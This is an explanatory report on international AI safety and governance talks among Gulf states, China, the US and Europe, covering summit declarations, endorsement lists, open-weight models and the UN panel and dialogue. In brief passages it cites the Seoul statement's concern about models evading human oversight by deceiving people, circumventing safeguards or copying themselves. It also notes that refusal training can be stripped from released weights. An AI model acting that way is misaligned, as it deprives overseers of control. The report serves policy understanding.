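# International dialogue on AI safety and governance between the Gulf states, China and the West

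## The parties, the kinds of meeting and what "open" AI means

International dialogue on AI safety and governance takes place in meetings where governments, companies and scientists discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence and the rules for building and using it. "Safety" covers accidents, misuse, and the chance that people lose control of very capable systems. "Governance" covers the laws, technical standards and voluntary promises that might prevent these harms. The talks took their present shape in November 2023, when the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. China sent a delegation, which was rare at the time. Soliman (2023), in *AI global governance regime gradually taking shape*, named Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) as the Middle Eastern states that stood out in the wider discussion.

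Much of the dialogue concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Rival governments have signed joint statements about these models. They have made much less progress on models that anyone can download and run, which several of the participating states have good reasons to favor.

### The Gulf states

The Gulf Cooperation Council has six members: Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman. They matter to AI diplomacy because they have the capital and energy for very large data centres, and because they buy American chips and use both Chinese and American technology. Research groups in the region also train their own open models.

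In these talks, "the Gulf" mostly means the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which are rivals. Saudi Arabia aims to become the third-largest provider of AI infrastructure, after the United States and China, and Dawn's *Saudi Arabia stakes $1tr on AI ambitions* described fierce competition from the UAE, which has been investing for years. The other four states play smaller parts. Qatar was deepening its cooperation with Washington in November 2026, alongside the UAE and Israel, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026). Bahrain comes up mainly as a country where Chinese firms have built data centres and telecom networks. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) also lists Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE among these countries. Kuwait and Oman have mostly stayed in the background.

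The UAE wants to build the infrastructure that powers the most advanced models and chips rather than match the United States at making them, according to i24NEWS's *UAE bets on US AI as Gulf emerges as battleground* (2026). Its main project is a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reported will be the largest facility of its kind outside the United States. G42, an AI company with Abu Dhabi state backing, is developing a 1-gigawatt computing cluster there with American partners. Two other Emirati bodies often appear at international meetings. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) is a state research institute that makes the Falcon family of models, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), founded in 2019, trains researchers and also builds models.

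The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), a government agency created in 2019, is responsible for Saudi AI policy. HUMAIN handles the commercial work. It started in May 2025 with money from the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, and it builds models and runs data centres and cloud services. King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), a research university on the Red Sea coast, does much of the scientific research. *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026) reported that by September 2026 HUMAIN was turning to outside investors while the kingdom reined in its spending.

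Saudi Arabia and the UAE deliberately buy from both American and Chinese suppliers. *Trump's AI thaw*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), describes the Gulf governments as trying to become neutral hosts that every power needs. They learned the risk of depending on one supplier in late 2023, when the Biden administration in effect barred Nvidia's best chips from Saudi Arabia and the UAE for fear that the chips would reach China. Chinese firms then offered AI platforms with few or no conditions on their use. The second Trump administration eased the restrictions, and G42 sold its sensitive Chinese-linked holdings to calm American worries, but neither country broke with China. Alibaba Cloud opened its second data centre in Dubai in October 2025.

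The Saudi company HUMAIN has ties to American, French and Chinese companies. It has said it will buy 600,000 chips from Nvidia. The French model developer Mistral (2026) announced a collaboration with HUMAIN on 24 August 2026. Ten days later HUMAIN launched humain-m3, an Arabic model. According to Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3*, it is built on a model by the Chinese company MiniMax, with additional training on more than a trillion tokens (word fragments) of Arabic text.

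These dependencies differ in kind. The US government can stop the next shipment, because it licenses exports of advanced chips and requires a licence for other goods as well when the buyer is on its Entity List. The Chinese government could stop the next model release, but it could not take back a model that HUMAIN has already downloaded.

### China, the United States and Europe

The Chinese government wants economic growth from AI and a say in the world's rules for it. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers*, drew on dozens of interviews and concluded that growth was the higher priority, and that official support for safety work probably owed more to the wish for a role in international discussions than to deep worry about the risks. After President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China and the United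 States, as leading AI powers, needed to work together (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). In July President Xi Jinping presented China as the leading advocate of open-source AI. But Quartz (2026) reported the same month that Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on foreign access to the country's most capable models, so official support for openness may be limited.

Scientists and former officials conduct much of China's dialogue on AI safety. Their shared platform is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they launched beside the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test advanced models and research their risks. Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA represents China abroad and advises the government but does not test models itself, and that its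 exact tie to the state is unclear. It is a coalition of existing institutions, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* lists eight founding members, including Peking University and two government-affiliated think tanks. The association is centred at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where it has its address and telephone number.

Another founding member, Shanghai AI Lab, is state-backed and does run safety tests. In 2025 it worked with Concordia AI to publish a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, together with test results. Concordia, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, hosts a forum at Shanghai's annual World AI Conference and writes the newsletter from which many foreigners learn about Chinese safety work.

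American officials want to keep the US lead over China, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called "of utmost importance" in a May 2026 interview. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that he also described a planned protocol to keep the most powerful models from non-state actors. The government's testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, but most of the knowledge is in the large laboratories, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each publishes a frontier safety framework, a document that sets out how the company will measure severe risks and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold.

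Europe's two main bodies are the EU AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal authority under the EU's AI Act to supervise the makers of general-purpose models. The UK institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has technical staff who test models for abilities such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. European governments also want computing power that neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off, and Gulf money helps them get it. In 2025, for example, France and the UAE agreed on a 1.4-gigawatt AI campus. Shared rules are harder to agree on. ECFR urges Europe and the Gulf states to use the AI Act as a common basis, but concedes that the act bans real-time biometric surveillance of the public, a practice Gulf governments regard as essential to internal security.

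### Track 1, Track 1.5 and Track 2

Diplomats classify meetings by who takes part. Track 1 meetings are between officials. The Center for Data Innovation defines Track 1.5 as meetings that bring together officials and outside experts, and Track 2 as meetings that include only people without an official role.

The US–China talks of September 2026 were Track 1. Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip controls out of the talks. Within a week the governments had agreed to set up a regular AI dialogue, with a round in November, and a channel for reporting incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Only officials can make such an agreement, but they can also waste the chance. The Biden administration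 held one AI meeting with the Chinese government, in Geneva in May 2024. Ryan Hass, a former US official now at the Brookings Institution in Washington, calls it "shambolic" because the two delegations arrived with different ideas of the agenda.

The China–US dialogue held in Beijing in August 2026 is an example of Track 1.5. Chinese agencies, local authorities and think tanks met American participants, including the Asia Society. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) lists AI as a subject alongside trade and political trust. Such a meeting cannot bind anyone, but it can give participants access to senior leaders. China Daily (2026) reported that Wang Huning, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest body, received the American delegates.

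Brookings and Tsinghua have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. In Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, another former official who takes part, said that serving officials have no time for hundred-hour discussions, so outsiders explore where policies might overlap, and governments keep "total deniability" about whatever comes out. That deniability also lets a government walk away from the result without consequences. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the US think tank IAPS, warns that experts who compare notes on dangerous capabilities may end up spreading them. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), at which Chinese and Western scientists have met since 2023, also belong to Track 2.

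### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

An AI model is a file of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on its own servers, and users send questions through an app or a programming interface. The strongest American models work this way. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Open-source AI, in the strict sense, also requires enough code, enough information about the training data and enough legal freedom for an outsider to study and rebuild the system. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, adopted a definition along these lines for AI in 2024.

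Hardly anyone in diplomacy keeps to this distinction. For example, *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* (Liu, 2026) calls MiniMax's model open-source, but the expert in the article describes MiniMax as supplying a technical framework and the initial weights. Supplying the weights is enough to make a model open-weight, but the expert's description doesn't cover the training data.

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, cut off an account, repair a fault overnight or withdraw the model altogether, although a competitor can still acquire some of the model's abilities by training a new one on its answers, a technique called distillation. The developer loses these controls once the weights are public, because nobody has a list of the copies and deleting the original file does not affect them. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has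 the weights can remove the refusals with a modest amount of further training. A licence can forbid misuse, but courts can enforce it only against people within their reach. Models derived from the published weights also remain in use if the original is withdrawn. If MiniMax took its model off every website tomorrow, humain-m3, which is built on it, would go on working in Riyadh. HUMAIN plans to publish the weights of humain-m3 too once it has finished its safety work, according to Middle East AI News (2026).

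The size of a released model somewhat limits who can run it. humain-m3 has 428 billion parameters, which at one byte each take up 428 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. But a company, a university or a well-funded criminal group can rent the hardware.

Developers cannot take back open weights once they have released them. Safety officials see this as the main problem with open weights, but it is a large part of the appeal for a government that has already lost access to American chips once.

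### Wording, rules and conduct

A norm is a shared expectation of how states or developers should act, whether or not it is legally binding. Summits produce many sentences that look like norms, so it helps to ask whether each meeting led to shared wording, a rule that a government then adopted at home, or a change in someone's behavior.

In an invented example, ten governments meet in Muscat and sign a statement that, before releasing a model's weights, developers should check whether the model can help to make a pathogen. At this stage the governments share only wording. A year later, one of them writes the check into its law and the other nine do nothing, so the rule exists in one country. A laboratory there runs the check on a model it had planned to publish, gets a bad result and withholds the weights, so its conduct has changed. If the laboratory had already been running the same check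 for years, neither the law nor the statement would explain its decision.

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that no Chinese company that signed the 2024 Seoul summit's safety commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy.

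## Summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi: what was agreed and who signed

The main government texts in this dialogue come from four summits: Bletchley Park in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. None of these texts is a treaty, so a government that endorses one takes on no legal duty and faces no penalty for ignoring it. However, other governments can quote the text back to it.

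### How a summit text is made

The host drafts a text and sends it to the invited governments, whose officials negotiate the wording. Each government then decides whether to endorse the text as a whole. A government that objects to a sentence has to get it changed beforehand or decide whether to endorse the text anyway.

Most of the wording of a summit declaration is settled before the leaders arrive. EU delegations received a revised draft of the New Delhi text, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), nine days before the participants adopted the declaration. The draft had blanks for the number and names of the endorsing countries. Otherwise it matches the final version almost word for word, and the later edits mostly corrected spelling and grammar.

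The Paris text was still changing three days before the summit opened. In the draft of 7 February, the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the participants declared that they had worked towards a "mapping" of existing AI governance. Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, described a working group of 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society groups that met for seven months to produce this mapping. The final text omits it, and the governments merely take note of discussions in other international bodies. The published versions don't show who wanted the change.

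Singh and Verdier, an Indian and a French official, chaired that group and described its work in a statement under their own names. Hosts often do the same. At Bletchley, the British government published its *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) alongside the declaration that all the countries had agreed. A chair's summary can be much franker than a declaration because it commits only the chair, so it is a mistake to cite one as the view of all the countries present.

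The lists of endorsers also change after a summit, so signature counts from that week may be unreliable. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, almost a year after the summit. The first list for Paris, in the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has 73 entries. It includes Estonia twice, as well as bodies that aren't governments, such as the AI company Hugging Face and the university Sciences Po. The French presidency later cut the list to 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The Emirati state news agency had reported 61 countries, in Aletihad's *61 countries agree on 'open, inclusive, ethical' AI at summit in France* (2025).

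### Bletchley: catastrophic harm, with China in the room

The governments at Bletchley gave the plainest warning of the summit series. The UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) states that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either because people misuse them deliberately or because developers lose control of a system whose behavior doesn't match human intent. The governments were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

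The signatories also agreed that developers of unusually powerful systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing. The governments would develop a shared scientific understanding of the risks, an effort that led to the International AI Safety Report, and write domestic policies to match.

These promises are loosely worded. On frontier risks, the governments resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", which leaves each of them to judge when action is appropriate. They accepted that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and laws. They set no threshold and no deadline, apart from a plan to meet again in 2024. This wording probably made it easier for the United States and China to endorse the same declaration.

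Inclusion was already a secondary theme in 2023. The governments wanted to narrow the digital divide and help developing countries build their own AI capacity.

Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Saudi Arabia and the UAE were the only Gulf states among them. Attendance at the summit was capped at 100 people, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

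On the second day of the Bletchley summit, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU met ten companies to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants, including the governments of the United States, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and the companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China and the Gulf states had helped describe the danger on the first day but were not at this meeting.

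### Seoul: thresholds, without China

The Seoul summit produced three texts at two levels, all collected in the Australian government's *Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On 21 May, leaders of the same ten countries and the EU that had discussed testing at Bletchley signed a general declaration and an annex on cooperation in safety science. They backed a network of AI safety institutes and pledged to "protect and promote democratic values", a phrase that China and the Gulf monarchies would have found awkward to endorse.

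On 22 May a larger group of ministers issued a separate statement in the name of 27 countries and the EU. Saudi Arabia and the UAE joined this statement, but China did not. The statement omits the reference to democratic values. A second official copy, *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, has the same list of ministers. Compared with the Bletchley list, it adds Mexico and New Zealand and omits Brazil, China and Ireland, though the EU still represented Ireland.

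China did not sign the most specific text on risk that any of the four summits has produced. The ministers said a model could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting around its safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without permission. They also listed what an assessment might take into account, including how well a model's safeguards hold up against deliberate attack.

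The ministers then planned to work together, and with companies and researchers, to find the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without further protection, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* overstates this a little by presenting it as an agreement to set "red lines", since the ministers had agreed only to look for them.

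Still, this was a defined task with a deadline, which is rare in these documents. When the deadline came, the governments in Paris adopted a statement that contained no threshold or proposal for one. They commended the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments launched there, including the safety pledges companies made in Seoul.

At Seoul, inclusion became one of three declared priorities, alongside safety and innovation. As part of this, the ministers recognized that testing methods should account for cultural and linguistic diversity, which matters to any government whose citizens will use AI systems in Arabic.

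### Paris: a change of subject, and two refusals

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and invited far more people. According to CSIS, more than 1,000 participants came from over 100 countries. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to talk about opportunity, and France announced commitments to invest more than €109 billion in its AI sector.

The declaration reflects the same shift. Its full text names only one specific risk from AI, to the integrity of information (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Otherwise, safety appears mostly in a list of qualities AI should have: "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". A footnote in the French presidency's version limits the whole document to civilian uses.

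The governments said much more about inclusion. They listed access to AI and the digital divide first among their priorities, followed by gender equality, linguistic diversity, human rights, the environment and the avoidance of concentrated markets. Nine countries, not including China or any Gulf state, founded a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The UN Secretary-General made the case for inclusion in his speech to the summit, warning of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots".

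The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement, for nearly opposite reasons. CSIS reports that the Americans disliked its emphasis on multilateral governance and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The Trump administration had been in office for three weeks, and DW (2025) reported that Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris against "excessive regulation". A British spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't adequately address the harder national security questions.

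China and the UAE both signed the Paris AI summit declaration. The UAE is on both the first list of signatories and the final one in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025). Saudi Arabia is on neither. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported on the day that the French presidency had said more countries might still join, but the final list has no Gulf state other than the UAE.

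Some who had welcomed the Bletchley summit criticised the Paris one. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, urged countries not to sign the declaration. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits.

### New Delhi: everyone signs, and the word "risk" disappears

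India held the next summit, the first of the series in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Participants adopted the New Delhi Declaration on 19 February 2026, and the full text is in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "harm". The closest passage is a short section on secure and trusted AI, in which the governments agree that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important. To address these, they rely on voluntary measures by industry, technical solutions, and policies that "enable innovation". They also recognize a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that anyone may use.

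Most of the declaration is about access. The governments want more affordable AI, better connectivity, training for workers and officials, and shared infrastructure for science. Each aim has an accompanying initiative, such as a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, but the governments' commitments to these initiatives are very weak. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in a text of a few pages, and the governments "take note" of something six times, which in diplomatic usage means acknowledging a document without adopting it. Companies made separate promises outside the official text. One was to produce evidence on how AI affects jobs and skills, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.

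The latest official figure for endorsers of the New Delhi declaration is 91, given in the Indian government magazine New India Samachar's *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026), in its issue for 16–31 March. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 88 endorsers on 21 February and 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined. The Belgrade embassy's list has 89 names: 87 states, the EU, and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. It includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, so it evidently dates from between the two IANS counts.

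The list includes the United States, China, Britain, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Oman, but not Bahrain, Kuwait or Qatar. None of the three late additions is a Gulf state. Rival governments endorsed the text, including Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and the United States and Cuba. A declaration that all of these governments could accept in the same week could not have committed any of them to much.

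### Who endorsed each text

The table follows the official lists. "No" means only that a government is not listed. The United States and Britain publicly declined to sign the Paris text, but other governments may be missing for more ordinary reasons. Oman, for instance, was not at Bletchley.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul leaders, 2024 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
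| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| European Union | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| UAE | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Oman | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar | No | No | No | No | No |
| Official list | UK government | Australian government | Australian government | Élysée | Embassy of India, Belgrade |

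Of the governments in the table, only the EU has endorsed all five texts. The UAE has endorsed all but the Seoul leaders' declaration. The United States and Britain have also endorsed four each, and China three. Saudi Arabia has endorsed three, all but the Seoul leaders' declaration and the Paris text. No other Gulf state had endorsed any of the texts before 2026.

### What the texts say about open models

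The Bletchley Declaration does not mention open-source AI or open weights. It uses the word "open" once, to describe how the governments would contribute to international discussions.

The Seoul ministers came closest to treating public release as a safety matter. They recognized their role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of "commercially or publicly available frontier AI models". "Publicly available" could refer to free chatbots, downloadable model weights, or both. If it covers both, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, whose own institutes publish models, accepted in 2024 that governments should manage the risks of frontier models that anyone can download. The ministers' interest in whether safeguards withstand attack would also count against open weights, since anyone who has the weights can train the safeguards away. But China, whose developers now publish the strongest open-weight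 models, did not join this statement.

In Paris, governments moved open AI models from the list of problems to the list of solutions. They named "solutions" as one of three guiding principles and said these would focus on "open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks". The qualification preserves each country's right to make its own rules, and the governments attached no risk to openness. Elsewhere in the statement, "open" has a looser meaning. The English version includes ensuring that AI is "open" among its priorities, where the French version has "ouverte à tous" (open to everyone), which refers to access, not to publishing model weights.

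Of the four summit texts, only New Delhi's contains the term "open-source". The term appears in the section on economic growth, where the governments suggest that open-source AI applications can, "where appropriate", help systems spread and adapt across sectors. An application is a program built on top of a model, and its code can be open while the model stays on a company's servers. A government could therefore endorse this sentence without taking a view on open weights.

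None of these texts contains the word "weights" or a test for when a developer should withhold a model. A laboratory in Abu Dhabi or Hangzhou that wants to release a powerful model can fairly cite the Paris language in its favor, and an official who wants the model tested first can fairly cite the Seoul ministerial statement.

### Whether breadth cost the summits their safety commitments

Between Bletchley and New Delhi, governments appear to have traded safety language for broader support. The number of endorsers rose from 29 to 91, while the word "risk", which appears more than a dozen times in the Bletchley Declaration, does not appear in the New Delhi declaration. At Bletchley, governments wanted developers to test their systems and to be open about how they would measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The New Delhi declaration instead recognizes the importance of voluntary, industry-led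 measures, and it does not mention Bletchley or Seoul.

The loss is real, but it is much less clear that breadth caused it, because the order of events doesn't fit that explanation well. At Bletchley, the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and the UAE all accepted the sentence about catastrophic harm, so a strong warning did not in itself drive away any of these very different governments. The weaker Paris text attracted more countries than Bletchley but lost the United States and Britain, and Britain objected partly because the text treated security too lightly.

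New signatories do not fully explain why the declarations moved away from risk. Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the New Delhi declaration. These 26 governments had warned of catastrophe at Bletchley, but a little over two years later they signed a text that does not contain the word "risk". Some, including the United States and Britain, had changed leaders in between. The summit hosts had also changed, and France and India both preferred to talk about growth and access.

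The New Delhi text drops several elements of the Paris text, which Washington had refused to sign. It omits the references to inclusivity, diversity, gender equality and human rights, along with the language about UN processes, and refers instead to national sovereignty, national laws and many voluntary initiatives. These changes appear to meet each of the American objections, but the evidence is circumstantial because no public record of the bargaining shows who asked for what. If India did make concessions to secure the American signature, it seems to have given up the language of Paris, because the Bletchley language had already been dropped by then.

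No summit host has asked ninety governments to endorse the Bletchley sentence on severe risks, so the claim that a broad coalition can't agree on such risks is untested.

Defenders of the New Delhi summit reply that inclusion is a norm in its own right. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, argued in Millennium Post's *AI for All* that the world had accepted the idea of "democratising" AI so that its services reach everyone. The declarations from all four summits include some promise to spread AI's benefits, while no single sentence about its dangers appears in all of them. Inclusion also has practical value, because rules written by eleven governments, however strict, will not apply in most of the places where a downloaded model is used. Governments are more likely to keep such rules if they helped write them and got something in return.

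The New Delhi declaration was also the first summit text since Bletchley that both the United States and China signed. China had stayed out of a text the United States signed at Seoul, and the United States had stayed out of the one China signed at Paris, so getting both to sign was an achievement for Indian diplomacy.

The reply works better for attendance than for content. The inclusion promises, judged as strictly as the safety promises, are also mostly wording. The governments at New Delhi took note of a charter on access to AI resources, but they pledged no money or chips and set no date. The United States and China both endorsed the text, but it contains nothing about dangerous models that either could hold the other to. In September 2026 the two countries agreed, in their own separate talks, to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

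### Geneva in 2027 and the UAE in 2028

Switzerland will host the fifth summit, themed "Bridging Innovation and Trust", in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists its two priorities as using AI for prosperity and progress and fostering its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", so the word "safe" is back, at least in the host's description. The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the CERN physics laboratory until 2025, to shape the summit and its practical results. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society will be able to comment at a series of preparatory events called Road to Geneva.

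The UAE is to co-chair the Geneva summit and host the next one in 2028, although the Swiss government did not mention the co-chair in its August announcement. India likewise co-chaired the Paris summit before hosting the one in New Delhi. Emirati officials have so far endorsed texts that other governments drafted. As hosts in 2028, they will write the first draft and will have to decide whether to put open models in the section on risk or the section on growth.

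## The United Nations, the Shanghai organisation and the American-led partnership

Each AI summit so far has had a new host, and each host could change the agenda, as France did in Paris. A standing body can keep the same agenda for longer. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The United States launched a supply-chain partnership called Pax Silica that December, and China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026. All six Gulf states belong to the UN, but they have made different choices about joining the other two.

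### The UN's scientific panel

UN member states promised a panel and a dialogue on AI in the Global Digital Compact of 2024. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025 with resolution 79/325, which covers only non-military uses of AI. The panel gathers evidence for governments, companies and outside groups to discuss at the dialogue, but neither the panel nor the dialogue can make rules.

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel's 40 seats, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, helps run the dialogue. The candidates came through an open call and an independent review. Those chosen serve in a personal capacity rather than for a government or employer, and no more than two may share a nationality.

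In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegation argued that the UN was exceeding its mandate. The panel still includes two Americans, the computer scientist Vipin Kumar and the linguist Martha Palmer. The two Chinese members are Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud business, and Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The Europeans include Bernhard Schölkopf, a German machine-learning researcher, and Sonia Livingstone, a British scholar who studies children's lives online. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

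The panel released a preliminary report about a week before the dialogue met. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings briefing, summarises its findings. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, which leaves roughly 10% for everyone else, including the Gulf states and Europe. The panel also found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lagged behind.

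Bengio, Ressa and their colleagues write that in all AI policy, governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. Yet the panel made no policy recommendations. Its chairs argued that recommendations would politicise its work, which is a reasonable fear when the country with three-quarters of the computing power has already voted against the panel's membership. But leaving them out also lets governments praise the report without accepting anything in particular.

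Aneja and Gupta (2026), of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, argue in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the panel described harms without saying clearly enough which companies and governments were responsible for them.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said it gave every country a seat at the table. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 of the UN's 193 member states, with over 60 ministers and more than 3,000 participants in all. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the session. Aneja and Gupta saw the choice of chairs as an effort to shift influence away from the Western countries that usually dominate such forums.

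A six-month consultation came first, and organisations and individuals sent in more than 1,500 written submissions. In the results published by ITU, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with the skills, computing power and institutions a country needs to use AI and have a say in it. Most other groups put safety first. The submissions aren't a survey, since people chose whether to write, and Aneja and Gupta report that civil society sent the most. But the results are consistent with the summit declarations, whose content governments decide and which have moved from safety towards access. Ministers from countries with few data centres may also doubt that rules about frontier models are their most urgent concern.

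The main speakers disagreed along familiar lines:

- **United States.** Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, stressed adoption, economic growth and individual liberty. According to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which cites Reuters, the Americans argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs.
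- **China.** The same report has Chinese officials presenting their country's cheap, open-source models as a public good that could narrow global inequality in AI.
- **European Union.** Roberto Viola, the senior European Commission official for digital policy, asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.
- **UAE.** Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI, wanted governments to shift from regulation to "governance of impact and outcomes", and from individual models to whole systems of government, industry and society. Aletihad's *On behalf of UAE President, Omar Sultan Al Olama participates* (2026) adds that he described a plan to use AI agents in half of government operations within two years.

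Al Olama did not spell out what his position means for open-weight models. Testing a model before release regulates the model itself, whereas a government that regulates outcomes waits to see what people do with it. By then, nobody can recall the weights. His position suits the UAE, which publishes its own Falcon models, and is also common among people who doubt that anyone can judge a general-purpose model in advance.

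Aneja and Gupta overstate the "absence" of the United States, since Strickland spoke. But the United States sent only an adviser to a meeting that dozens of ministers attended, and their larger point is that the dialogue is weaker when the country with the most influence over the industry takes little part in it.

The session produced a summary by the co-chairs, not a negotiated declaration. Like the chairs' summaries from the summits, it does not commit any government. According to CADE, the recurring themes were the AI divide, human rights, the protection of children and cooperation between countries. The co-chairs also recorded calls for investment in computing power, data and skills, so that developing countries can build and govern AI as well as use it. Governments ranked their priorities in a similar order in the consultation.

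One practical idea from Geneva was the "Dialogue of Dialogues", which Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes as a way to connect the many existing initiatives without creating a world regulator. Small groups of countries would work on a shared problem, such as detecting deepfakes or pooling computing power, and others could adopt the results. Costa Rica suggested "minimum viable interoperability" as a first target for 2027. Countries would agree on common terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and ways to evaluate models in several languages.

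These tasks are modest but useful, because regulators who sort risks into different categories cannot easily compare their findings. Chatham House concedes that the arrangement could not bind the United States or China.

The dialogue may not last long enough to do this work. A second session will take place in New York in May 2027. Experts in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues pointed out that the General Assembly has so far mandated no later session, although the panel has a three-year term. More than 500 of the written submissions asked for the process to continue. A new Secretary-General couldn't abolish the dialogue alone, because it rests on a General Assembly resolution, but Chatham House warns that he or she could give it less priority.

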